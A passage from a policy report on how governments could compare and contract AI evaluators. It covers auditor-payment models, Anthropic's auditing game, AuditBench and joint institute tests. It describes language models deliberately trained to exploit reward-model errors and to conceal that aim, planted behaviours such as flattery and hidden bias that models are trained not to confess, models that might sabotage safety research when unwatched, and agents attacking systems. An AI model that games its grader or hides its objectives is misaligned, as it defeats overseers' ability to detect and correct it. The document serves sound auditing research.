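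The SEC mostly checks procedure. Kane (2020), then head of its credit ratings office, explained that its examiners look at whether a rating agency follows its own methods and manages its conflicts of interest. The law does not let the SEC tell rating agencies what methods to use.

### The board that was never created

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a more drastic remedy proposed by Senator Al Franken. A board, rather than the issuer, would choose the agency that gave the first rating to each structured finance product (a security built from a pool of loans such as mortgages). The issuer could buy more ratings afterwards. The board could assign agencies by lottery or rotation, and would review how accurate each agency's ratings had been.

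The final law required the SEC to study the idea. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC then had to set up the system unless it found a better one. But the SEC's own summary emphasises that the law tells it to act as it "determines is necessary or appropriate", wording that left plenty of room for delay. In December 2012 the SEC's staff set out three options: an assignment system, changes to an existing programme for unsolicited ratings, and other ways of paying agencies. They recommended a roundtable, the law firm Orrick reported at the time. The SEC held the roundtable in May 2013 but did not set up an assignment system. The requirement was still in the US Code in April 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Study and rulemaking on assigned credit ratings*.

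Supporters argued that assignment would stop issuers from shopping for the first rating and give small agencies a chance to build a record. Opponents said that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work would have less reason to improve, and that the board might assign a complicated security to an agency that did not understand it. Someone would also have to set the fees. Investors might take an assigned rating as the government's opinion and stop checking for themselves, a risk Congress told the SEC to study.

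The argument about competition is weaker than it sounds, because the rating agencies had been competing largely for issuers' favour. The worry about government approval is more serious, as federal agencies' reliance on FedRAMP certifications suggests. But the biggest difficulty may be how long it takes to learn whether a rating was right. In Gujarat a second team could check a pollution reading within days, and the researchers could pay auditors for accuracy the following year, whereas a mortgage security's record may take a decade to build up. Assigning work to rating agencies removes their reason to please issuers, but without a quick check they have little reason to work hard. Sharing out the work by past accuracy would still have been better than letting issuers choose.

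### Capture, skill and candour

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in 1971. An industry stands to gain a great deal from the few rules that govern it, while each member of the public has little to lose, so the industry works much harder to influence the regulator, and over time the rules come to suit it. Duflo and colleagues considered whether capture explained why auditors' readings clustered just under Gujarat's pollution limit, since a captured regulator might have set the limit where most plants could barely meet it. They rejected this explanation because the backchecks showed no such cluster. The limit was strict enough, but the auditors were hiding how many plants exceeded it.

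An evaluator who isn't paid by a company may still favour it, because they hope for a job there or have come to share its views. Some psychologists argue that auditors who are deeply involved with a client cannot be impartial even if they try. The Gujarat results are encouraging, because the same audit firms reported quite differently once the plants no longer paid them. But those auditors spent about three days a year at each plant. An assessor who works inside an AI company for months gets to know its staff much better, so changing who pays might do less to protect their judgement.

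Central payment also moves the risk of capture to whoever runs the pool. An agency that has already promised its minister a new AI system may want a clean report as much as the seller does. Duflo and colleagues warn that even the backcheckers might start colluding with the auditors if the scheme ran longer than two years.

A head-to-head comparison would have shown which of Gujarat's audit firms could measure soot accurately, but not what they would report to the board, which depended on who had hired them. Assigning evaluators at random and paying them centrally would make a weak evaluator more honest, but no better at finding flaws. A buyer of AI evaluations therefore needs to measure evaluators' skill and also control how they are hired and paid.

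### A model of payments to AI auditors

How a government pays for honest and careful auditing also matters. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to compare two ways of paying private auditors of AI companies. One is a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. The other pays every auditor, but the government takes the money back if it learns that the auditor missed something.

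In the model, an auditor first decides whether to be careful or cheap. A careful auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a cheap one never does, but being careful costs one unit more. AI companies can see which kind of auditor they have, and then decide whether to take safety precautions, which slow them down. The government cannot tell the auditors apart. With a payment of 1.2 units, and companies that behave safely only under a careful auditor, the auditors' profits are:

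| | Bounty for each catch | Payment withdrawn after a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Careful auditor | –1 | 0.2 |
| Cheap auditor | 0 | 0 |

The bounty fails because companies behave when a careful auditor is watching, which leaves the auditor nothing to catch and no bounty to earn. Auditors then stop paying for good tools, and the companies go back to cutting corners on safety. Under the other scheme, a careful auditor earns money for keeping companies safe. When Bova et al. turned 20% of that payment into a bounty, the scheme collapsed.

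Gujarat's bonus was closer to the second scheme. It rewarded auditors for matching the backcheck, whether the plant was clean or dirty, so they had no reason to hope for violations or invent them. Bova et al. point out that bounties would give auditors a motive to exaggerate.

The model is a thought experiment, not evidence about real auditors. It has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies, which gradually copy their most successful peers. With only 10 AI companies, a more realistic number for the most advanced models, the payments help less. The second scheme also fails if companies will be unsafe whatever the auditor does, because a careful auditor then loses its payment too often to cover its costs. The paper discusses capture but leaves it out of the calculations, so nobody in the model can bribe an auditor. It also assumes that the government will learn about missed flaws from later incidents,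 which could take years, and some missed flaws would never be discovered.

Bova et al. warn that a reputation system that gives auditors high marks for catching unsafe companies works like a bounty, and could fail in the same way once companies improve. This warning applies directly to published hit rates. Planted flaws avoid the problem because the organiser decides how many there are, so a careful evaluator always has some to find.

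## What happened when several evaluators examined the same AI model

In 2025 Anthropic planted a flaw in a language model and had four teams of researchers look for it without telling them what it was. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues call this an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. It was close to a head-to-head comparison, except that the teams had unequal access to the model.

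### A model trained to please its grader

Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second AI model that scores the chatbot's answers by imitating human ratings. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot with information about those mistakes could exploit them to get high scores instead of helping the user. Anthropic deliberately gave its model the objective of getting high scores in this way.

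The organisers invented 52 mistakes that reward models supposedly make, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to answers that tell the user to see a doctor. They trained the model on fake articles, memos and abstracts, written by an AI, that credited a fictional Oxford study with discovering these mistakes. They then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five too, and sometimes even a new one described in a news article in its prompt. Besides the 47 habits, the model had apparently learned a general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. The organisers also trained it to hide this aim when questioned.

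Each team was to explore the model freely for about a day. The organisers would then point out its odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and ask for the cause and a list of related behaviours. To succeed, a team had to trace the habit to the supposed mistakes of reward models and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Hours with at least one person working | Total hours of work | Found the objective? |
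|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | The same, but without one type of analysis tool | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Messages to the model only | More than 14 | More than 70 | No |

The hours for the first three teams cover the time until they discovered that the model knew about the mistakes. They discovered this by finding the fake documents, which were about 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the largest training dataset. After that the work was easy, because they could search for more documents or ask the model to list the mistakes.

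Team 1 used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components and shows which texts activate each one. When the team entered a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors", a component linked to reward models' mistakes became active. Team 2 chatted with the model and listed its strange behaviors, then used the same tool.

Team 3 worked without the autoencoder. It wrote the start of the model's answers as if the model were reminding itself what to leave out, then let the model finish them. Some of the answers mentioned reward models and the Oxford study, which gave the team terms to search for in the training data.

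### Why the four results do not make a ranking

Team 1 needed about a twentieth of the hours that Team 2 spent, but the organisers formed Team 1 only after one of its members had solved the problem. Anthropic had planned a single team with autoencoders. A member in New York found the fake documents in 90 minutes, before most of the others, who were in California, had woken up. The organisers then put that researcher and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. Team 1's 90 minutes is therefore the time of the fastest person in a larger group, selected after the result was known. Developers who entered many models on Arena and published the best score benefited from the same kind of selection.

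Team 4's failure is harder to interpret. It had neither the training data nor the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves). Its members came from outside Anthropic, and it had one day for the second part, while the others were allowed two. With so few teams, nobody can tell how much each difference mattered. The weights were not essential, because Team 3 had them and never used them. The training data probably mattered a lot. Marks and colleagues think that without it, Team 4 had too many possible explanations to rule out.

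Still, Team 4 could have succeeded. Team 3 had learned of the Oxford study just by questioning the model, which would describe the mistakes in detail to anyone who asked about that study. Team 4 never asked, and it identified less than 15% of the behaviours. An agency that saw only this figure might remove the team from its list of approved evaluators, even though outside evaluators often have no better access than Team 4 did.

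Mistakes by the organisers also helped the teams. The organisers had meant to remove certain tags from the training data but left them in 44 of about 70,000 examples, and Team 2 used the tags to draw out more of the model's strange behaviour. Team 3 first found the fake documents by searching for "Carlos Mendoza", a name that the AI writing them often gave to invented people. Marks and colleagues believe the team would have found the documents anyway within its next few searches. But an evaluator could game later exercises by learning to look for traces like these.

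The game was probably too easy in one way, because the fake documents spelled out what the model had learned, which a developer's real training data might never do. It was probably also too hard in another way, because few developers would deliberately train a model to hide its objective.

### AuditBench's 56 models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams in an auditing game with an AI agent so that the game would be easy to repeat. The agent starts each investigation with no memory of earlier ones. They also built 56 target models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. For example, one model flatters every user, another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people from Anthropic.

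They planted each behaviour in four ways. They first trained the model on either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour or 40,000 documents that described it. Then they trained it not to confess, either by just showing it better answers or by penalising confessions as well. All the main targets started from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each target with each of 13 set-ups, for a total of 11,648 investigations, which is more than any buyer could afford from human teams.

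| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, and a helper model that gets the target to continue pieces of text | 58.0% |
| Chat, and a helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Chat, and a helper model that writes the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, and reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
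| Chat, and a method that alters the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

Without the helper model, the three best tools added nothing. The agent often failed to use them, and it never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. Other tools did harm. Agents that read Petri's reports asked the target roughly a third as many questions of their own, and many of those questions followed up ideas from the reports. Altering the target to make it more honest led it to claim faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them.

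Marks and colleagues' fastest auditor used a sparse autoencoder, but the same type of tool gave little benefit overall in AuditBench. An agency reading evaluators' proposals should therefore not give too much weight to a long list of tools.

The way the researchers planted a behaviour affected the agent's success at least as much as the choice of tool did. On models that had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against confessing, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on average across all the set-ups, and 86.6% with the best tool. On models that had learned it from conversations and received the stronger training, the average was 22.2%. With these models, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and nine of the 12 did worse.

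An organiser who built every target from documents would thus greatly favour evaluators whose methods suit such targets. The ranking also depended on the target's behaviour. One model gives way to users even when they are wrong, and the agent identified it in 41 of 64 runs with Petri's reports, compared with 17 with chat alone. Another model withholds information to protect animals, and the agent identified it in 37 runs with the reports, compared with 60 with chat alone. The ranking of detectors in the TrojAI contest similarly changed with the type of target. An agency that expects a particular kind of fault in its own systems would learn more from the results for that fault than from an overall score.

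AuditBench's scoring would need to change before it could be used to compare firms. The agent could make nine wrong guesses for every right one without penalty, but a client would have to investigate all ten. Llama also had quirks before anyone planted any, so some of the guesses scored as wrong may have described real problems.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test AI models. In November 2024, their international network published a trial in which the US, UK and Singapore institutes all tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The institutes wanted to see whether they would get the same results, so they gave the model standard public questions and planted nothing in it.

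Three institutes got different scores at first when they tested the same model on a set of school mathematics problems. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, Singapore found that the model solved 89.9% of the problems, while the US institute got 96.4% and the UK institute 94.8%. All three had shown the model eight worked examples first, and the US and Singapore had used the same eight. The institutes then compared code and read through the model's answers together. They traced the gaps to the limit on answer length and to the software that extracted the final number from the text. After the corrections, Singapore's figure was 96.2%.

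Singapore first measured a failure rate of one problem in ten for the model, but the true rate was about one in 26. Nobody who saw only the first result would have had a reason to doubt it. Disagreement between evaluators is often the first sign of a mistake, which is a good reason to have several do the same job at least occasionally, even if nobody ranks them.

The gap on a reading test had a different cause. The US institute scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and the UK at 73.3. The US team let the model reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the other two gave it basic instructions. All three figures could be right, because a model does better with careful prompting. An agency whose caseworkers will write prompts without much care might find the lower figures more useful, while one worried about what a determined attacker could get out of a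 model would want the highest. An organiser has to tell evaluators whether to measure how a model performs with basic prompting or how well it can perform with careful prompting. Otherwise it may mark down an evaluator that did good work but measured the other one.

In the network's second exercise, in 2025, the institutes divided the work instead of repeating it. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Singapore tested two models in ten languages, and the other institutes judged the answers in languages their staff spoke. Japan and Australia each reran one language with slightly different computing set-ups. Some human judges changed their verdict when they saw the same question again, so a small difference between two firms' counts of harmful answers means very little.

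In the third exercise, the UK, the EU and Australia ran two AI models on two sets of hacking puzzles. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the three began from the same settings and then each changed different ones. This time most of the changes made little difference, which surprised the researchers. Neither new instructions nor the removal of one of the models' tools had a significant effect on the success rate. Only a higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, clearly hurt one of the two models. The choice of puzzles had by far the largest effect.

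That result is reassuring because it suggests that evaluators can get similar results without agreeing on every detail. However, the institutes that produced it had first agreed on a common starting point. The models were also inconsistent. One had mixed results on 45 of the 79 puzzles in the easier set, solving each in some attempts and failing it in others, and the other had mixed results on 39. Two equally good evaluators who each made one attempt would therefore often have reported different results.

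The whole network seems to have stopped running exercises after the third, in which the United States did not take part. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later exercise that had been published.

The US and UK institutes had also both tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in 2024. But MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) quotes a description of these as "separate but complementary tests", so the two sets of findings were no easier to compare than those of the embedded assessors at OpenAI.

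### Singapore and South Korea build the same test twice

Of these exercises, the one in June 2026 came closest to comparing evaluators. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Singapore and South Korean institutes tested the same three AI agents on the same 12 office tasks. In one task, an agent had to send a meeting summary to an outside company without revealing that its own side was considering suing that company. Each institute designed six of the tasks, and both ran all 12, ten times per agent.

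The institutes used the same marking criteria and the same AI model to apply them, but they built their test software separately and did not try to remove every difference. The table gives the share of runs in which an agent did everything correctly and leaked nothing.

| Tasks | Agent | Singapore's result | South Korea's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed by Singapore | A | 16.7% | 15.0% |
| | B | 58.3% | 35.0% |
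| | C | 23.3% | 26.7% |
| Designed by South Korea | A | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| | B | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| | C | 19.2% | 18.3% |

In five of the six pairs, the two scores are within five points of each other, and on each set of tasks both institutes ranked the agents in the same order. The exception is agent B on Singapore's tasks, where the gap is 23 points. Chance would rarely produce a gap that wide between two sets of 60 runs, so a difference between the two set-ups probably caused it.

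Baek and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The institutes had connected the agents to different versions of the email, database and other tools, and simulated the user differently. Marking errors may have contributed too. When people checked a tenth of the runs, they agreed with the AI marker on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in South Korea's. A run on Singapore's tasks had to meet about ten criteria, so one wrong mark could change the result for the whole run.

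Some of the smaller gaps come from how unfinished runs were counted. Singapore left out 17 runs on South Korea's tasks because the agents had not finished within the step limit. If it had counted them as failures, its figures for the three agents would have been 20.0%, 33.3% and 16.7%, all within two points of South Korea's. Neither way of counting is wrong, but a buyer comparing the published percentages would not know that different numbers of runs had been left out.

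The agents' ranking was less stable on a more lenient measure, the share of individual correctness criteria that an agent met. On South Korea's tasks, agent B came first in Singapore's runs with 93.5%, while agent A came first in South Korea's with 90.2%. Agent C came second in Singapore's runs and last in South Korea's.

The institutes also found a problem that could affect any evaluator's clean report. In one run, an agent had to summarise a list of software issues while removing private data. It read only the titles, so it never saw the private data and could not leak it. The AI marker called this safe. The human checker said the run had not tested the agent's safety, which seems right. An evaluator that never gets a system to the point where it could go wrong will report no faults, and its client might conclude that the system is safe. The institutes dealt with this by reporting how often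 a safety criterion had not applied, and a contract could require evaluation vendors to report the same figure.

None of the exercises in this section compared commercial vendors. The auditing game used researchers, AuditBench used software, and the joint tests used public institutes that had no sales to lose and were free to share their code. Competing firms would be much less willing to debug each other's work, so mistakes like Singapore's might go uncorrected for longer. Singapore's assurance pilot did not provide a comparison of vendors either, because its testers worked on different systems.

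### How access, data and computing change the findings

In ordinary work, evaluators rarely have equal access to models, and even one evaluator's access may vary between jobs. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute could read the full chains of thought of Anthropic's models when testing whether they would sabotage safety research, but could not read those of OpenAI's GPT-5. With the same skill, the institute might therefore uncover more in one company's models than in the other's. Souly and colleagues add that they could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is confident it won't be caught.

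In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) separated the effects of access, data and computing, which the auditing game had mixed together. They trained small neural networks as simulated auditors many times, with different amounts of each resource. Access ranged from seeing only a model's answers to seeing several of its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between question and answer. Data meant the number of questions the auditor could ask the model, and computing meant the size of the auditor's own network.

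In the first task, the auditor had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. Asking more questions and using more computing power helped, but access to the model's internals added little. This makes sense because the estimate depends on average answers, which anyone can estimate by asking enough questions.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes replaced the model's answer to a question with its answer to a different one. Auditors that saw only the answers did no better than guessing, with an AUC (the measure TrojAI used) of about 0.5, however much data or computing they had. Their AUC rose when they could also see the model's raw score for each answer, and rose again when they could see its hidden layers. An agency that suspects a seller of this kind of cheating would waste its money if it paid an evaluator for more hours without giving it better access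 to the model.

The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors who had 3,000 sample conversations but could not see the hidden layers had an average AUC of 0.90. Seeing one hidden layer raised this to 0.98, and auditors who saw one layer but had only 100 conversations still reached 0.92. Seeing more layers added almost nothing. A developer that refuses to give access to its whole model might therefore agree to reveal one layer, and on this task the auditor would lose very little.

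Some models were harder to audit than others, even with the same access. Auditors that saw only the text of the replies had an AUC of 0.91 on one language model and 0.78 on another, so an organiser that gave two firms the same access to different models would still be treating them unequally.

The auditors also did much worse on types of lies they had not trained on. Even with the most data and access, their average AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and on two of the models it fell to about chance for one type of lie. Extra data often made this worse, probably because the auditors learned details specific to the lies in their training set. This is some of the clearest evidence that practice on one kind of planted flaw may not carry over to another. It may apply less to human evaluators, who, unlike these small networks, can change their approach when a target surprises them.

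Giving the model under test more computing does not always change the findings either. In the network's third exercise, one model used up its computing allowance in about 81% of its failures on the harder puzzles, so the testers doubled the allowance. The success rate hardly changed, because the model had mostly been repeating itself. An organiser could run a trial like this before setting a common budget. If extra computing makes no difference, a modest limit will keep costs down without disadvantaging any evaluator.

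Access can also be so limited that a comparison would be pointless. Goyal and colleagues describe the only outside investigation of the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which METR published in August 2026. Three researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance, and they could not query the main model involved. Another firm with a month and full access would very likely have found more, even if it were less skilled.

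### Faults in the test itself

Evaluators can also disagree because the test is broken. Seah and colleagues found that one hacking puzzle told the models to open a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py". This error caused four of one model's ten attempts to fail. Another puzzle required a file from the internet that the test computers could not reach, and both models failed it every time. An evaluator who reported only the scores would have attributed these failures to the models.

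Other benchmarks have such faults too. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes an inspection of cybersecurity benchmarks for 15 kinds of failure. The reviewers judged whether a failure was present separately from how much it had changed the score, because they could not always measure the effect. In some cases the original settings may be impossible to reconstruct. An agency that wants to check an evaluator's work should therefore ask for the settings and logs along with the report, since they may not be available later.

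Experienced testers make these mistakes too. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It also disclosed that a setup error had given the models extra access at the start. The institute deserves credit for disclosing the error, which let readers account for it when judging the result.

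An error like this would do more damage to a comparison of evaluators if it affected only some firms' copies than if it made the task easier for all of them, because the organiser might mistake the setup error for a difference in skill. The organiser can guard against this by having someone outside the contest attempt the whole exercise on each copy first, and by reading the logs of any firm whose result is far from the rest before publishing a score.

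## How a government contract could require the comparison

The researchers and public institutes that examined the same models all did so voluntarily. A commercial evaluator with a reputation to protect may refuse unless it would lose business by staying out, and several security companies did refuse to take part in MITRE's tests. A government could require participation in the contracts under which its agencies hire evaluators, so that those that refuse would lose that work.

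### Existing proposals

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose an "auditor of auditors" for the firms that examine the most advanced AI companies. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit that Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal. The AI version would set standards, accredit auditors, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. To limit capture, its board would include many people from outside the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members.

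They suggest that one way to check an auditor's work is to have a second auditor repeat the audit with equivalent access. They also want someone to measure how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. This is close to a head-to-head comparison, but it measures agreement, and two auditors can agree because both missed the same flaw. Planting flaws beforehand would provide known answers to check their findings against. For audits of a whole company, though, repetition may be the best check available, because it is hard to plant a flaw in how a company makes decisions.

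Brundage and colleagues also want governments to require audits by accredited firms before they buy AI for high-stakes work such as health and defence. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among the many contributors. These organisations would gain from the extra demand but would also have to face the inspections.

In *Putting Teeth into AI Risk Management*, Schoemaker (2024) makes a similar recommendation, based on the Pentagon's experience with cybersecurity. Schoemaker, an Air Force major, wrote the paper at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. The Pentagon at first let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In a 2022 survey of 300 defence suppliers, 70% claimed to comply based on a self-assessment, but only 13% met the minimum requirements. The Pentagon's first plan for outside audits covered too many suppliers. After suppliers and some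 agencies objected, the Pentagon cut the number from 221,286 to 78,085.

Frank Kendall, who later became Air Force Secretary, objected to the plan for a different reason. It would in effect have let private assessors decide which companies could bid, and he thought that decision belonged to the government. Schoemaker therefore recommends using outside auditors only for riskier AI systems and leaving final approval to officials.

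The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) is a proposal for US states about AI sellers rather than evaluators. It recommends standard contract clauses because only 2.4% of the provisions in the state AI contracts it analysed dealt with fairness and accountability. It also describes cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract that others can adopt. A state with no AI specialists could similarly use the results of a federal comparison, but a badly designed comparison would then mislead many buyers at once.

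None of these proposals would score evaluators on a common set of known flaws. The design below would. It isn't taken from any of the proposals, but most of its parts are already in use somewhere.

### A design for the contract

Suppose GSA sets up a purchasing agreement for AI evaluation and admits six firms based on their written proposals. Each firm's first order is to take part in a comparison for a fixed fee.

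GSA would run the agreement, and NIST would be responsible for the test. NIST already runs sealed tests of AI models, and its budget does not depend on any agency's AI project going ahead. It could hire a contractor to build the targets. An outside reviewer should also check NIST's methods. Britain's technology department, DSIT, has published a procurement notice for a review of how the UK AI Security Institute assesses risk, and that review would be a reasonable model.

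Every firm that wants to be paid for finding faults in AI systems would have to enter the comparison, except firms that only build data sets. This would be a large change from how agencies look for evaluators now. When NIST (2025) sought firms that could help it test advanced models, it asked for up to 15 pages on their knowledge, experience and technical staff, who needed three to five years of work in AI. It did not ask for a measured result, but early market research normally doesn't.

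The targets would be eight AI systems containing 40 planted flaws in total. The number per system should vary, with perhaps nine flaws in one and none in another. A firm that knew each system had exactly five would stop looking after the fifth, and a system with none would show which firms report problems that aren't there. NIST could start from models whose developers publish the weights, so it wouldn't need any company's permission to alter them. It should plant the flaws in several ways, since AuditBench's results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target.

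Each firm would get identical copies of the targets, the same three weeks and the same computing budget. It could bring its own tools, but the targets would stay on government computers. It would also name the people who took part and promise to make them available for agencies' orders. GSA would have to clear the exercise with the companies that supply the firms' AI tools. Brundage and colleagues warn that AI companies enforcing their rules against misuse can suspend the accounts of people doing honest safety tests, and a suspension in the second week would ruin a firm's score.

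Two graders who don't know which firm wrote a report would check each finding. A firm gets a hit if it describes the planted behaviour and gives steps that reproduce it. A real problem that nobody planted earns separate credit. If the graders can't reproduce a finding even after asking the firm for help, they count it as a false alarm. NIST might use AI to match findings to the list of flaws, but a person should confirm every rejection. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) notes that no federal acquisition rule yet covers agencies' use of AI in evaluating bids.

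Firms would see their draft scores and have ten working days to appeal to a grader who had not worked on the round. If an appeal revealed a mistake in the list of flaws, NIST would rescore every firm. After the appeals, NIST would publish each firm's hit rate, false alarms and margin of error, including the results of any firm that tried to withdraw after seeing the targets.

The comparison would take place every year on new targets, with an extra round halfway through the year for newcomers. A firm that scored below a pass mark could take only small orders until a retest, held within six months. If it failed again, GSA would drop it from the agreement until it passed a later round. Agencies would choose among the remaining firms. But where an AI seller would otherwise choose its own evaluator, GSA would assign one at random and pay it from a central fund, as the researchers did in Gujarat.

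The annual round would still show evaluators at their best, so agencies could also plant a few faults in real jobs and send the results to NIST, which would combine them into a second published figure.

### Qualification rules, conflicts of interest and protests

Congress restricts tests that a firm must pass before it can win a contract, because an agency could use such a test to shut out newcomers. Under section 3311 of title 41 of the US Code, an agency must justify this kind of "qualification requirement" in writing and make it no more restrictive than necessary. It must estimate the cost of the testing and give interested firms a prompt chance to qualify. A separate law puts similar duties on the Pentagon.

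NIST could publish the kinds of flaw it plants, the scoring rules and the pass mark without revealing the flaws themselves. But the agency must also tell any firm that fails specifically why, and that would reveal what NIST had planted. This is another reason to retire targets after each round.

GSA could probably avoid most of these duties by admitting firms first and comparing them afterwards, because the law covers demonstrations that come before an award. But firms that hold places on a multiple-award contract are generally entitled to a fair opportunity to compete for each sizeable order. In its original request for proposals, GSA would therefore have to announce the comparison, the pass mark and the penalty for failing, and it could not add them later when it became unhappy with a firm.

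Small firms have a further protection. If an agency rejects a small business because it doubts the firm can do the work, the Small Business Administration (SBA) can review and overrule the decision. GSA would need to agree with the SBA in advance on how to treat a small firm that fails the comparison.

Federal rules on contractors' conflicts of interest would mostly affect the company that builds the targets. If it also sold evaluations, it would know the answers, could plant the kinds of flaw its own methods find, and would be grading its competitors. The contract should bar it from entering the comparison and from advising anyone who does. This is a real loss in a small field, since the people best able to build a difficult target are often good at auditing one. University researchers could build the targets without taking a firm out of the market. Kendall's objection also applies, so a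 NIST official should approve the final scores even if contractors do the grading.

A company that loses a federal contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which normally decides within 100 days. If the company files early enough, the agency usually has to pause the award or the work. GAO reviews whether the agency followed its announced criteria and judged reasonably, but does not score the bids again. An agency with a written scoring rule, saved logs and reproducible findings should be able to show that it met this standard. But a protester's lawyers can often see confidential records under a protective order, so NIST should assume that a protest will expose the answers. A firm that GSA dropped from an existing agreement would probably have to bring a contract claim instead, which can take much longer.

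### The EU's tender for evaluation services

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for the most capable models, is already a large buyer of evaluations. The EU AI Act Newsletter describes the office's €9.08 million tender for technical help with AI safety. Five of the tender's six contracts each cover one risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and wider social harms. The sixth is for software to test AI agents.

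The AI Office has since picked a group led by the consultancy Capgemini for work on cyber risks, apparently under this tender. According to *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment* (Woollacott, 2026), the group includes the consultancy Wavestone and LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory. Capgemini will model cyber risks, develop evaluation tools, design methods for checking compliance and assess models on request.

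Dividing the work by risk makes sense for a buyer that needs specialists. But each contractor examines something different, so the work produces no comparison between them, as with the embedded assessors at OpenAI. Capgemini's group will also develop the tools as well as carry out assessments, which is efficient, but it would be unwise to let the group build a test of its own skill.

The European Commission's *Artificial intelligence act* tender notice says that the new evaluation tools will be private to the Commission, so AI companies cannot train their models on them. The AI Office could also keep a set of targets with planted flaws private, and have two contractors examine them before it relied on either contractor.

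The AI Office is also working on a scoring system for the outside evaluators that AI companies hire. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. The system would score evaluators on their qualifications and their independence from the company, including its money and management. The Commission wants evaluators to have the necessary skills and expertise in the risk, but its summary of the workshop mentions no practical test. The system could therefore end up closer to accrediting evaluators than to measuring their hit rate. The Commission says its views may change, so it could still add a measured result.

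### Forty flaws and two evaluators

Suppose the first round is closer than in the earlier example. Evaluator A again finds 70% of the planted flaws, this time 28 of 40, and evaluator B finds 22.

| | B found it | B missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A found it | 18 | 10 | 28 |
| A missed it | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Total | 22 | 18 | 40 |

The 26 flaws that both found or both missed do not help to separate the firms. That leaves 14, of which A found ten and B found four. If the firms were equally good, each of the 14 would be like a coin toss, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction would be

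$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{14}{0} + \binom{14}{1} + \binom{14}{2} + \binom{14}{3} + \binom{14}{4}}{2^{14}} = \frac{2942}{16384} \approx 0.18$$

Two equally good firms would produce a gap this large nearly one time in five. A may well be better, but 40 flaws are not enough to show that by the usual 5% standard.

If the same pattern held in a larger test, NIST could work out how many flaws it would need. Let $d$ be the share of flaws on which the firms differ, here 14/40 or 0.35, and $\delta$ the gap between their hit rates, 0.15. For an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% level, the number is roughly

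$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{d} + 0.84\sqrt{d - \delta^2}\right)^2}{\delta^2} \approx 120$$

If each firm examined different flaws, NIST would need about 160 flaws per firm, because one firm might get easier ones. Having every firm examine the same flaws would cut the work by about a quarter.

Both calculations assume that each flaw is a separate test of skill. But a firm whose tools happen to suit a particular model may find several of its flaws for the same reason. Suppose each model has $m$ flaws, and the results within a model have a correlation of $\rho$. Then $n$ flaws give about as much information as this number of unrelated ones:

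$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

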